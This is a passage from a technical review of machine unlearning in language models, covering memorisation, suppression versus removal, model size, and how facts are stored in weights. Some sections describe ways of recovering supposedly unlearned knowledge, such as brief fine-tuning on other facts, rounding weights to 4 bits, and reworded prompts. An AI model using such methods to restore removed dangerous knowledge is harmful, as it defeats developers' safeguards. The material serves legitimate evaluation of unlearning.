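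*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, 2026) offers a difficulty score that could help test the storage explanation. Researchers compute the score from a model's internal pathways before unlearning anything. Examples that proved hard to unlearn relied on longer and deeper pathways, close to the model's final layers, while easy ones relied on shorter pathways in earlier layers. The storage explanation would gain support if the score rose with a fact's popularity, and rose faster in larger models, although a long pathway does not necessarily mean that the model stores many copies of the fact.

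### When "memorised" means the opposite of popular

Studies of memorisation strength reach a similar conclusion about difficulty, but many define a memorised example in a way that excludes most popular facts. The usual score for an example in a classifier is

probability of a correct answer after training with the example − probability after training without it.

If 95% of models trained with a photograph label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.75. Unusual or mislabelled examples have high scores because a model cannot get them right by learning from other examples. A single web page about the capital of France would score close to zero.

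In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) used this score to build forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high memorisation. They judged each method by how closely its accuracy matched a retrained model's on forgotten, retained and new images. For most methods, the highly memorised images were hardest to unlearn. On the least memorised images, the original model did well without any unlearning because the retrained model gave almost the same answers. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that memorised examples are hard to unlearn because models tend to learn atypical examples late, after many updates. Removing them may therefore take more steps and do more harm to retained data.

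Methods that train a model on random wrong labels did better on highly memorised images than on the least memorised ones, where they drove accuracy far below the retrained model's. Like the least memorised images, popular facts need almost no unlearning if the developer only wants to remove the influence of particular pages. They are hard to unlearn only when the developer wants to remove the fact itself.

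*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) derives a lower bound on the difficulty of unlearning for methods that use only the forget set. The bound rises as a model retrained without the forget set depends more on the retained data. Such a model's knowledge of Paris would come almost entirely from pages that stay in the training set, so a method without access to those pages has little information about how much of that knowledge to keep.

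Zhao and colleagues found a second cause of difficulty, which they call entanglement. They measured it by taking the spread of final hidden states within the forgotten and retained sets of images and dividing it by the distance between the two sets' averages. Every method did worse when this ratio was high. All three of their memorisation groups had fairly high entanglement, so the two are not simply the same property. Nobody seems to have computed the ratio for popular and rare facts at several model sizes, though this would take little compute and would test whether popular facts in larger models lie closer to everything else.

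Sorting the forget set by memorisation also made unlearning more precise. Zhao and colleagues used a version of gradient difference to remove a mix of images with low, medium and high memorisation. On CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the match with retraining (where 1 is perfect) was 0.80 when they removed all the images at once, 0.88 when they removed one level at a time from low to high, and 0.63 when they removed three random groups in turn. Separating popular from rare facts, and tuning for each, might also make unlearning more precise in language models.

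For language models, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, measured Jang and colleagues' memorisation accuracy for each passage separately. They repeated the GPT-Neo experiment with 32 passages and stopped GA once the average fell to Jang and colleagues' threshold. At that point, five passages were still more than 60% memorised, while eight had fallen below 10%.

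Their alternative, selective gradient ascent, unlearns only passages whose memorisation is above a chosen limit and updates the list after every pass. Once no passage is above the limit, it unlearns whichever passages are currently most memorised until the average is low enough. With 16 passages, plain gradient ascent left an average of 5.0 passages above 60% or below 15% memorisation in the 125-million-parameter model, 4.6 in the 1.3-billion model and 7.0 in the 2.7-billion model. Selective ascent left 1.8, 1.0 and 0.8, respectively.

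Selective ascent, which made forgetting more even, barely lowered the larger models' dialogue scores. In the 1.3-billion model, the score fell from 12.9 to 12.6 with selective ascent and to 11.3 with plain GA. In the 2.7-billion model, both methods left it within 0.3 points of the original 11.2. The smallest model lost about 80% of its dialogue score under either method. The larger models therefore still retained more distant knowledge when forgetting was more even. But plain GA's forgetting was least even in the largest model, so comparing model sizes at the same average level of forgetting can miss passages that the largest model still largely remembers.

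## Does a larger model really forget, or only stop answering?

When an unlearned model stops giving an answer, it may have lost the information or may still hold it but fail to produce it. Among small models trained on invented biographies, the larger ones kept more of the information after they had stopped answering questions about it. A little further training can often bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge, and sometimes just rounding the weights is enough. Few of these tests compare model sizes, and those that do don't agree on a trend.

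### Suppression and removal

A model suppresses information if it no longer gives the information when asked in the trained form, although someone can still recover it. Removal means that the weights no longer hold it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a second world in which it is 1949, and in which the same developer trains a model and then unlearns the date. If unlearning removes the date, nobody can tell from the final weights which world the model came from. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

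I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Computing this for a real model would mean training it many times with different answers, so researchers try to recover the information instead. If they succeed, unlearning only suppressed the information, but if they fail, a different attempt might still recover it.

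Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove information or suppress it. Methods meant for removal change the weights, usually by gradient ascent. Methods meant for suppression try to block the output, for example by altering the prompt or the logits, though the information may stay in the model. But gradient ascent only lowers the probability of particular tokens in particular contexts, which can happen without the model losing the underlying fact.

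*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) distinguishes the possible outcomes of unlearning in a small network whose outputs indicate which features are present in an input. Training can make the output for one feature low even though a small change would let the network detect that feature again. The feature's internal contribution can also weaken, even when training adjusts only the outputs for other features. A low score on the forgotten item is therefore consistent with several different internal states.

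Whether a model really forgets or only stops answering affects comparisons between model sizes, because precision is damage relative to forgetting. Suppose a small and a large model both fall from 0.9 to 0.1 on the questions they should forget, while the small one loses 0.10 on retained knowledge and the large one loses 0.05. The large model looks twice as precise. If a deeper test then finds that the small model lost 0.6 of the underlying knowledge and the large one only 0.2, the damage per unit of real forgetting is 0.17 in the small model and 0.25 in the large one, which makes the small model more precise.

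### Unlearning invented biographies

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach looked for this kind of gap at four model sizes. They trained GPT-2 models (an older OpenAI design) with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city, worded using templates picked at random from a large set. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording.

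The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught them the format. They scored about 80% on questions about the other half, none of which appeared in training, and close to 99% on completing biographies. Models of different sizes therefore began with similar knowledge, unlike the Llama 3 models that Borisiuk and colleagues compared.

Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as the employer, for either the frequent group or an equally large group that had appeared at the normal rate. The forget set contained only questions and answers, and the retained data consisted of questions about the retained half of the people. Unlearning did not use the biographies. Afterwards, the researchers tested each model by asking which company a person worked for and by giving it the start of a biography, cut off just before the company's name.

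In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent with the retained data cut the score on the targeted employer questions to a similar level, below 20%, for people who appeared often in training and those who appeared less often. On the biographies, however, the model kept about 20% more of its accuracy for the people who appeared often.

Unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of a separate set of people, whose questions were in neither the forget set nor the retained data. Accuracy fell by 25% on questions about them and by 10% on their biographies. The score on the retained questions never fell below 0.99, because unlearning kept training the model on them, so a developer who checked only the retained data would have seen almost no harm.

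The gap between the two tests, averaged over four attributes and three random seeds, widened as the models grew across the four sizes. Larger models suppressed the answers better but kept more of the matching biographies. The same happened with SimNPO. Models of every size retained frequent biographies better than infrequent ones.

Krishnan and colleagues also trained the models to reply "I don't know" to the targeted questions. Accuracy on the biographies then never fell below 98% for either group. This is close to pure suppression, since the models learned a new reply and kept nearly everything they knew.

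Differences in settings may explain part of the size trend under gradient ascent. After a search, Krishnan and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a retained-data weight of 20 for the two smaller models, and 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 25 for the two larger ones. The smaller updates could by themselves have left more of the biographies intact in the larger models. The safest comparisons are between the 20- and 50-million-parameter models and between the 124- and 210-million-parameter models, because each pair shared its settings.

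### Incomplete forgetting, or a narrow request carried out exactly?

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that erasing information completely becomes harder as models grow. That interpretation is natural when the goal is privacy or safety. If a person has asked a developer to delete the name of her employer, it isn't enough for the model to stop answering direct questions about it when anyone can still get the name by typing the opening of her biography and letting the model finish it.

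But the biographies were never in the forget set. The models had not trained on the questions they were made to unlearn, so retraining without those questions would produce the same model. By that standard, ideal unlearning would have changed nothing, and any loss on the biographies is collateral damage. Unlearning did less of this damage to the larger models, so it was more precise in them.

The same runs can thus support opposite conclusions about size. The larger models did what was asked if the goal was only to change their answers to certain questions, and they spared nearby knowledge, but they forgot less of the fact itself. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of particular examples from removing a whole concept. That distinction applies here, except that these examples had no influence to remove. Most requests from the public concern the fact, and the larger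 models did worse on those.

It is less clear how the larger models kept the two forms apart. They may have lost only the link between a question about a person and the stored fact, or they may have learned to avoid the right answer whenever the prompt looked like one of the targeted questions. It would help to train the unlearned models on questions about other people and check whether the old answers return, but Krishnan and colleagues did not report such a test.

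### Real facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues ran their second experiment on OLMo-7B, using real facts that appeared either often or rarely in its pre-training text. "France" and "Paris" occur close together 18.4 million times in that text, while "Aruba" and its capital "Oranjestad" do so 44,341 times. They again tested the unlearned model by rewording each question, and by showing it a question with its answer and comparing the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

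Frequent facts usually survived better than infrequent ones on the reworded questions. When the model did stop giving the right answers about frequent facts, it still scored 99% or higher on the true-or-false test. A model could thus stop naming Paris as the capital of France and still mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true. For infrequent facts, scores on both the reworded questions and the true-or-false test fell further.

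The true-or-false test took its question-and-answer pairs from the forget set, so all of them were correct, and a model that had drifted towards replying "True" to everything would also have scored well. That drift can't easily explain the whole result, since scores did fall for infrequent facts. Including false pairs would have shown whether the drift occurred.

The measured collateral damage also depended on the form of the test. The model became worse at answering questions in its own words, but its scores did not fall on shortened versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which use the probabilities it assigns to given options. Much of the evidence that larger models lose less of their distant knowledge, including the MMLU results for Llama 3, comes from tests that use these probabilities, and those tests may have missed damage at every size.

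Krishnan and colleagues also found it hard to make OLMo forget safely. As they searched for unlearning settings, the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively.

### Further training on other facts

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearned facts could be recovered, mainly using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They split these facts, such as the dates of unrelated events, into two groups so that knowing one group would not help in guessing the other. They then trained the unlearned model on one group and measured its accuracy on the other. Since the training did not teach the facts in the second group, any improvement on them must come from information still in the weights.

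Deeb and Roger used gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers to unlearn facts the model had learned in pre-training. They looked at runs in which accuracy on retained knowledge had fallen by no more than 5%, which would normally count as precise. For every method, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on the second group.

That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, about 81% of its accuracy above chance would have been recovered, so most of the knowledge would have survived.

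Deeb and Roger also unlearned invented birthdays that the model had just learned in fine-tuning. They conclude that tests on such facts may overestimate how well unlearning holds. This caveat applies to several of the size comparisons, which use fine-tuned facts to give every model the same material. For example, the Qwen2.5 models, whose forget scores hardly varied with size after unlearning, had learned about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning.

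*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) compared models that had lost a skill with models that had never learned it, a comparison most such tests lack. The models predicted moves in recorded chess games, and the skill was escaping from check (a threat to the king). Some models learned the skill and then lost it through gradient ascent. Others trained on the same games but got no training signal for the moves played in check. The researchers compared models that predicted the other moves equally well.

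They then resumed ordinary training, still with no signal for replies to check. They measured the skill as the probability a model gave to legal escapes, divided by its total probability for legal escapes and moves that leave the king exposed. Within 12 training steps, this share rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 in the models unlearned by gradient ascent. It changed by less than 0.03 in the models that had never learned the skill. Nothing in those 12 steps taught the skill, so gradient ascent must have left most of it in the weights.

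Marosi and Antal restored the full training signal to models that had once had a skill and to models that had never been taught it, with both groups starting from the same score. The never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill. The models had 9.7 to 163 million parameters, so gradient ascent can suppress a skill even in models with far fewer than a billion parameters.

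### Rounding the weights

Developers often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.30 and 0.40, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Rounding turns both the old and the new weight into 0.30, erasing the change. If unlearning consists of many such small changes, rounding can partly restore the original model.

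Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded the weights of their 7-billion-parameter models after unlearning the Harry Potter books in MUSE. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after rounding, first for continuing passages word for word and then for answering questions about the books.

| Method | Forgotten passages, full precision → 4 bits | Forgotten questions, full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
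| Before unlearning | 99.7 → 94.0 | 47.1 → 38.1 |
| Retrained model | 14.5 → 14.0 | 30.3 → 24.4 |
| GA | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 29.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 4.7 | 0.0 → 3.5 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.0 → 49.2 | 23.3 → 36.0 |
| RMU | 11.1 → 8.4 | 22.4 → 11.2 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 34.0 |
| MASC | 0.9 → 0.9 | 30.9 → 25.5 |

After unlearning with SimNPO, the model appeared to have forgotten the books, but it reproduced much of their text once its weights were rounded. With gradient difference, rounding left word-for-word recall at zero but brought back the answers to questions, so one test isn't enough to show that a model has forgotten.

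At full precision, NPO with a KL penalty did the least damage per unit of forgetting on this task. But after rounding, the unlearned model scored 36.0 on the forgotten questions, close to the 38.1 that the original model scored after rounding. The method had done little damage partly because it had changed the model so little.

Plain GA and plain NPO stayed at or near zero only because both models had already collapsed. MASC's forgetting lasted through rounding without the model collapsing, and the rounded model scored close to the rounded retrained model on questions. However, rounding is a mild test, and the forgotten knowledge might still return after further training.

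Rounding could bias a comparison between sizes if larger models need smaller changes to each weight before they stop answering. The lower learning rate that Krishnan and colleagues chose for their larger models suggests that they do, although those models were tiny by current standards. Di Gennaro and colleagues did not report results after rounding for their Qwen2.5 series, but running that test would take little compute.

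### Tests across model sizes

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared RMU with filtering, which leaves medical text out of pre-training. They measured how much medical fine-tuning a model needed to match an unfiltered one, as a fraction of pre-training compute.

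That proportion fell with size for both approaches, but faster for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and one trained with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as many. The RMU model had started with a much higher loss on medical text, but that loss overstated how much medical knowledge it lacked.

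Part of this trend comes from measuring recovery as a proportion of pre-training. Larger models train on more text, so the proportion shrinks even if the absolute amount of fine-tuning stays the same. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports absolute amounts for a similar test. The figures below are millions of tokens of medical text needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

| | 113 million | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
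|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering, with gradient ascent during pre-training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

After RMU, the amount of training needed to recover the knowledge barely changes with model size. Because larger models are pre-trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, this amount still falls roughly tenfold as a share of pre-training, from about 0.0075% to 0.0007%. Compared with filtering alone, RMU increased the training needed for recovery by 34% in the smallest model and 47% in the largest, so by this measure it did not weaken with size. But Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that had seen little medical text and so had less knowledge to suppress than an ordinary model.

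The clearest trend is in the last row of the table, where Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pre-training every 50 steps to take one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Resistance to recovery grew from 3 to 20 times that of filtering alone. The effect also became more selective. For each unit of increase in loss on medical questions, loss on biology questions rose by 0.26 in the smallest model and 0.14 in the largest. With RMU, this ratio varied between 0.20 and 0.27 with no clear trend.

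This is encouraging for gradient ascent in larger models, but it isn't evidence about unlearning a finished model. The updates mostly kept the models from acquiring medical knowledge, and ordinary training had time to repair other abilities between ascent steps. Glarou and Jaggi pre-trained only one model of each size, and they used weaker ascent steps for the largest. Even for that model, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the pre-training text.

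Larger models may also recover faster because they learn faster. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, models that had never been taught a skill acquired it with a small fraction of the usual data, because the rest of their training had prepared them. Among models that were equally close to having the skill, each tenfold increase in size roughly halved the data needed. Quick recovery in a large model therefore doesn't prove that unlearning left more behind. Testing that requires a comparison with a model of the same size that was never taught the knowledge, and training one takes a lot of compute when the knowledge comes from pre-training.

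Results are also mixed when tests use prompts instead of training. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), the relation between parameter count and the knowledge that a cleverly worded prompt recovered varied with the subject and the unlearning method. On questions about politicians, one method lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score only from 55.5% to 50.6%, while gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered it to 29.4%. The paper attributes the difference to the path by which the model retrieves a fact, which gradient ascent disrupts and the other method leaves mostly intact.

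## How is knowledge spread over a model's weights?

A language model might store a fact in a few identifiable units, in several copies across its layers, or in a pattern of weights that overlaps with the patterns for many other facts. How the fact is stored affects how cleanly a developer can remove it. Since 2021, researchers have found units that strongly affect a model's recall of particular facts. They have also found that editing almost any layer can change the model's answer, wherever the fact seems to be stored.

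### A layer as a memory of keys and values

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately. It has two weight matrices with thousands of units, called neurons, between them. The first matrix compares the token's hidden state with one pattern per neuron, and a neuron becomes active when its pattern matches. The second matrix adds up one output vector per neuron, weighted by how active the neuron is.

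Researchers often treat the second matrix as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. The key might represent "the capital of France" and the value "Paris". For three facts, the simplest such memory is

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ.

Looking up the second fact means multiplying W by its key:

Wk₂ = v₁(k₁·k₂) + v₂(k₂·k₂) + v₃(k₃·k₂),

where k₁·k₂ is the inner product of two keys. Suppose every key has length 1. If the three keys are perpendicular, the inner products between different keys are zero and the lookup returns exactly v₂. Deleting the first fact by subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ then has no effect on the other two.

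Three perpendicular keys need at least three dimensions. In a plane, three keys can be spread at most 120 degrees apart, which makes each inner product −½. Looking up key 2 now returns v₂ − ½v₁ − ½v₃. Deleting fact 1 by subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ changes this to v₂ − ½v₃, which shifts the answer to key 2 by half of v₁.

In this simple memory the shift does no harm, because what remains is the memory that facts 2 and 3 alone would have produced. A trained network is different because training corrects for the overlaps. Suppose two facts have keys 60 degrees apart, and training has adjusted W until both lookups are exact. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ then changes the answer to key 2 from v₂ to v₂ − ½v₁. A memory trained only on fact 2 would still return v₂, so this shift is collateral damage.

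Gradient ascent makes the same kind of update. If the loss depends on the memory's output for key 1, its gradient with respect to W has the form gk₁ᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to that output. A step of size η therefore shifts the output for key 2 by ηg(k₁·k₂), whichever forget loss the developer uses. To leave the output for key 2 unchanged, the update could replace k₁ with a vector that is perpendicular to k₂ but not to k₁. This fails with three keys in a plane, because no direction in the plane is perpendicular to both k₂ and k₃.

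In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this crowding, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

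Overlap between features does little harm in ordinary use if those features are rarely present together, and the network can filter out small errors. Overlaps can also be small in a wide layer, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But an unlearning step changes the weights, so it can affect an overlapping fact every time someone asks about it. If real models store facts in superposition, removing one fact should slightly disturb many others and badly disturb the few with similar keys. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

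### A few neurons for each fact

Before the work on superposition, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had proposed a much more local account in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT-base, which fills in blanks in sentences and has 36,864 MLP neurons. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron at a time from zero to its normal activity in 20 steps and added up its effect on the probability of "Dublin". They kept the highest-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact.

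Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted their cut-off until the average was between two and five. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while two facts of different types shared 0.09.

Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. The neurons clearly matter, but about 70% of the probability remained without them, so the rest of the network must have carried much of the fact.

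Dai and colleagues also tried erasing whole types of personal fact by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Perplexity on places of birth rose by 107%, compared with 1.1% on other types of fact. For places of work, the increases were 141% and 10.1%. The edits were selective, but perplexity on places of birth was already 1,450 beforehand, so the model had little of that knowledge to lose. Removing a single fact this way, such as one person's birthplace, would probably harm others of the same type, since they share neurons.

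*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides more recent evidence for localisation. It identifies "entity cells" in Qwen2.5, which are single neurons linked to a particular person, place or thing. Multiplying such a neuron's activity by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it still wrote fluently and its knowledge of other entities stayed close to normal. Activating one of these neurons was often enough to make the model recall facts about the entity.

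The paper describes these neurons as access points. Disabling the neuron for France might therefore block access to the facts about the country's currency as well as its capital, while leaving those facts stored in other weights. Multiplying by a negative number is a stronger intervention than switching the neuron off, so the result doesn't show that the neuron's normal contribution is essential.

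### How causal tracing locates a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which layers a model uses to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. **Clean run:** The model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the hidden state of every token at every layer.
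2. **Corrupted run:** The researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input. The model loses track of the subject and usually gives a wrong answer.
3. **Restored run:** The noise stays, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with its saved clean version and lets the model finish.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run. Restoring the state recovered half of the lost probability, so that state carries a lot of information about the fact. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where that information passes through the model.

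Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

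They tested this with an editing method called rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of one MLP as a linear memory. ROME takes the subject's average neuron activity as the key k and searches for a value that makes the model give a new answer. It then changes the matrix to

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces and the vector Λ makes the new lookup exact. The factor C⁻¹ turns the update towards directions that other text seldom uses, which is the more careful update described above.

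The test set contained false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer for the edited subject, and how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters. "Fine-tuning" here means ordinary gradient steps on one layer.

| Model and method | New answer, original wording | New answer, reworded | True answer for similar subjects |
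|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Both methods installed the new answer, but only ROME left the answers for most similar subjects intact, so the way an update enters the weights strongly affects its precision. Fine-tuning did more damage in the larger model, but the new answer also carried over to more rewordings there, so the edits to the two models were not equally strong. Meng and colleagues also tried editing knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL. The new answer was more probable than the original one in only 28.7% of cases, barely more than with no edit.

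ROME overwrites an answer, which is easier to check than removing one. Its edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's famous landmark, so removing the whole association would take at least two edits.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. They traced each fact separately, then used ROME to edit it at nine layers. Editing methods such as ROME had usually targeted layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts outside that range, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

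The strength of the trace did not predict where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that can't be the whole reason tracing explained so little, because Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, another model and another dataset. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning and other editing goals, including erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer much as gradient ascent does. Across all these tests, tracing never explained more than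 an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where information passes during a computation, but that this is a separate question from where to change the weights.

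Later work has mostly supported this distinction, though not uniformly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated.

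A successful edit also does not prove that the edited part of the model is where the behaviour is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example in which editing a single attention head, one of the parallel units within attention, worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, even though localisation had clearly failed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) still cites Hase and colleagues' result as a reason to doubt the value of tracing before an edit. It also cites evidence that reported editing success falls sharply under conditions closer to real use.

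So an unlearning update can stop a model from naming Paris by changing some layer that overrides the stored fact. Gradient ascent moves the weights in whatever direction raises the loss fastest, without favouring those that hold the fact. This could be one reason Deeb and Roger recovered most of the supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little training on other facts.

### Copies for different kinds of question

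A fact may also survive unlearning because the model can produce it in more than one way. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models use different parameters for the same fact depending on the task format, and concludes that storage is partly organised by format. It cites earlier work that found that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored redundantly across layers. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes a similar claim about recall.

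If models store a fact separately for each task, that would explain why Krishnan and colleagues' models could stop answering questions about a person's employer and still complete that person's biography correctly. A forget set containing only questions would then leave the fact's other forms intact, but adding those forms would change more weights and risk disturbing more of the facts that share them.

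Other knowledge that a model seems to lose in an update may also remain in its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on new facts one after another and looked for earlier facts that it could no longer give in answer to any test question. The original training had raised the log-probability of a standard sentence stating the fact. For lost facts trained by repeating the same statement, the model kept about 69% of that increase. When asked about these facts, it mostly gave the newest fact instead.

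When the training used varied examples, only three facts were lost in this way. These experiments added facts rather than unlearning them, but they suggest that collateral damage from unlearning can also be suppression. If so, a developer might be able to repair some of it with little retraining, and a fall in question-answering scores would overstate how much other knowledge the weights had lost.

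### How much knowledge fits

A model's capacity limits how far apart it can keep its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity in bits. Specifying one employer from a list of 263 takes about 8 bits, because 2⁸ is 256. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, then used each model's loss to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

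With enough training, the best models of every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, storing one person's employer takes the capacity of about four weights. This is an average over the whole model, so the fact need not be held in any particular four weights.

The 2-bit figure depends on favorable conditions, in which the training data contained almost nothing except the facts and each fact appeared 1,000 times. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, although placing a special token before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Ordinary web text is probably more like this mixed data than like data containing almost nothing but facts.

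Estimates of how much real knowledge a model can store differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

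Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models without MLPs still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so attention can store facts too. But when each fact appeared only 100 times, removing the MLPs lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, so MLPs may be where models learn facts most easily.

Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity, so at least a quarter of the bits in the rounded weights carried knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that models pack knowledge very compactly across all layers. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A nearly full model has few idle weights, so an update that removes one fact almost has to change weights that other facts depend on. A model with spare capacity could keep its facts further apart, but the capacity figures don't show whether training separates them.

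### Separating memorised text from shared structure

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to divide the weights by how widely the model uses them, using the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. A small change to the weights raises the loss considerably in a sharply curved direction but barely affects it in a flat one.

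For a single memorised passage, some directions in weight space are very sharp, because a small change along them makes the model lose the exact wording. These directions differ between passages, so their sharpness largely disappears when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts rely on stay sharp in the average. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorised text to depend on directions that look flat in the average.

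They estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens. For each MLP matrix, they recorded its inputs and the gradients at its outputs, and used these to split the matrix into components ranked by curvature. In three late layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, they kept the most curved components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They also edited the 1-billion-parameter version.

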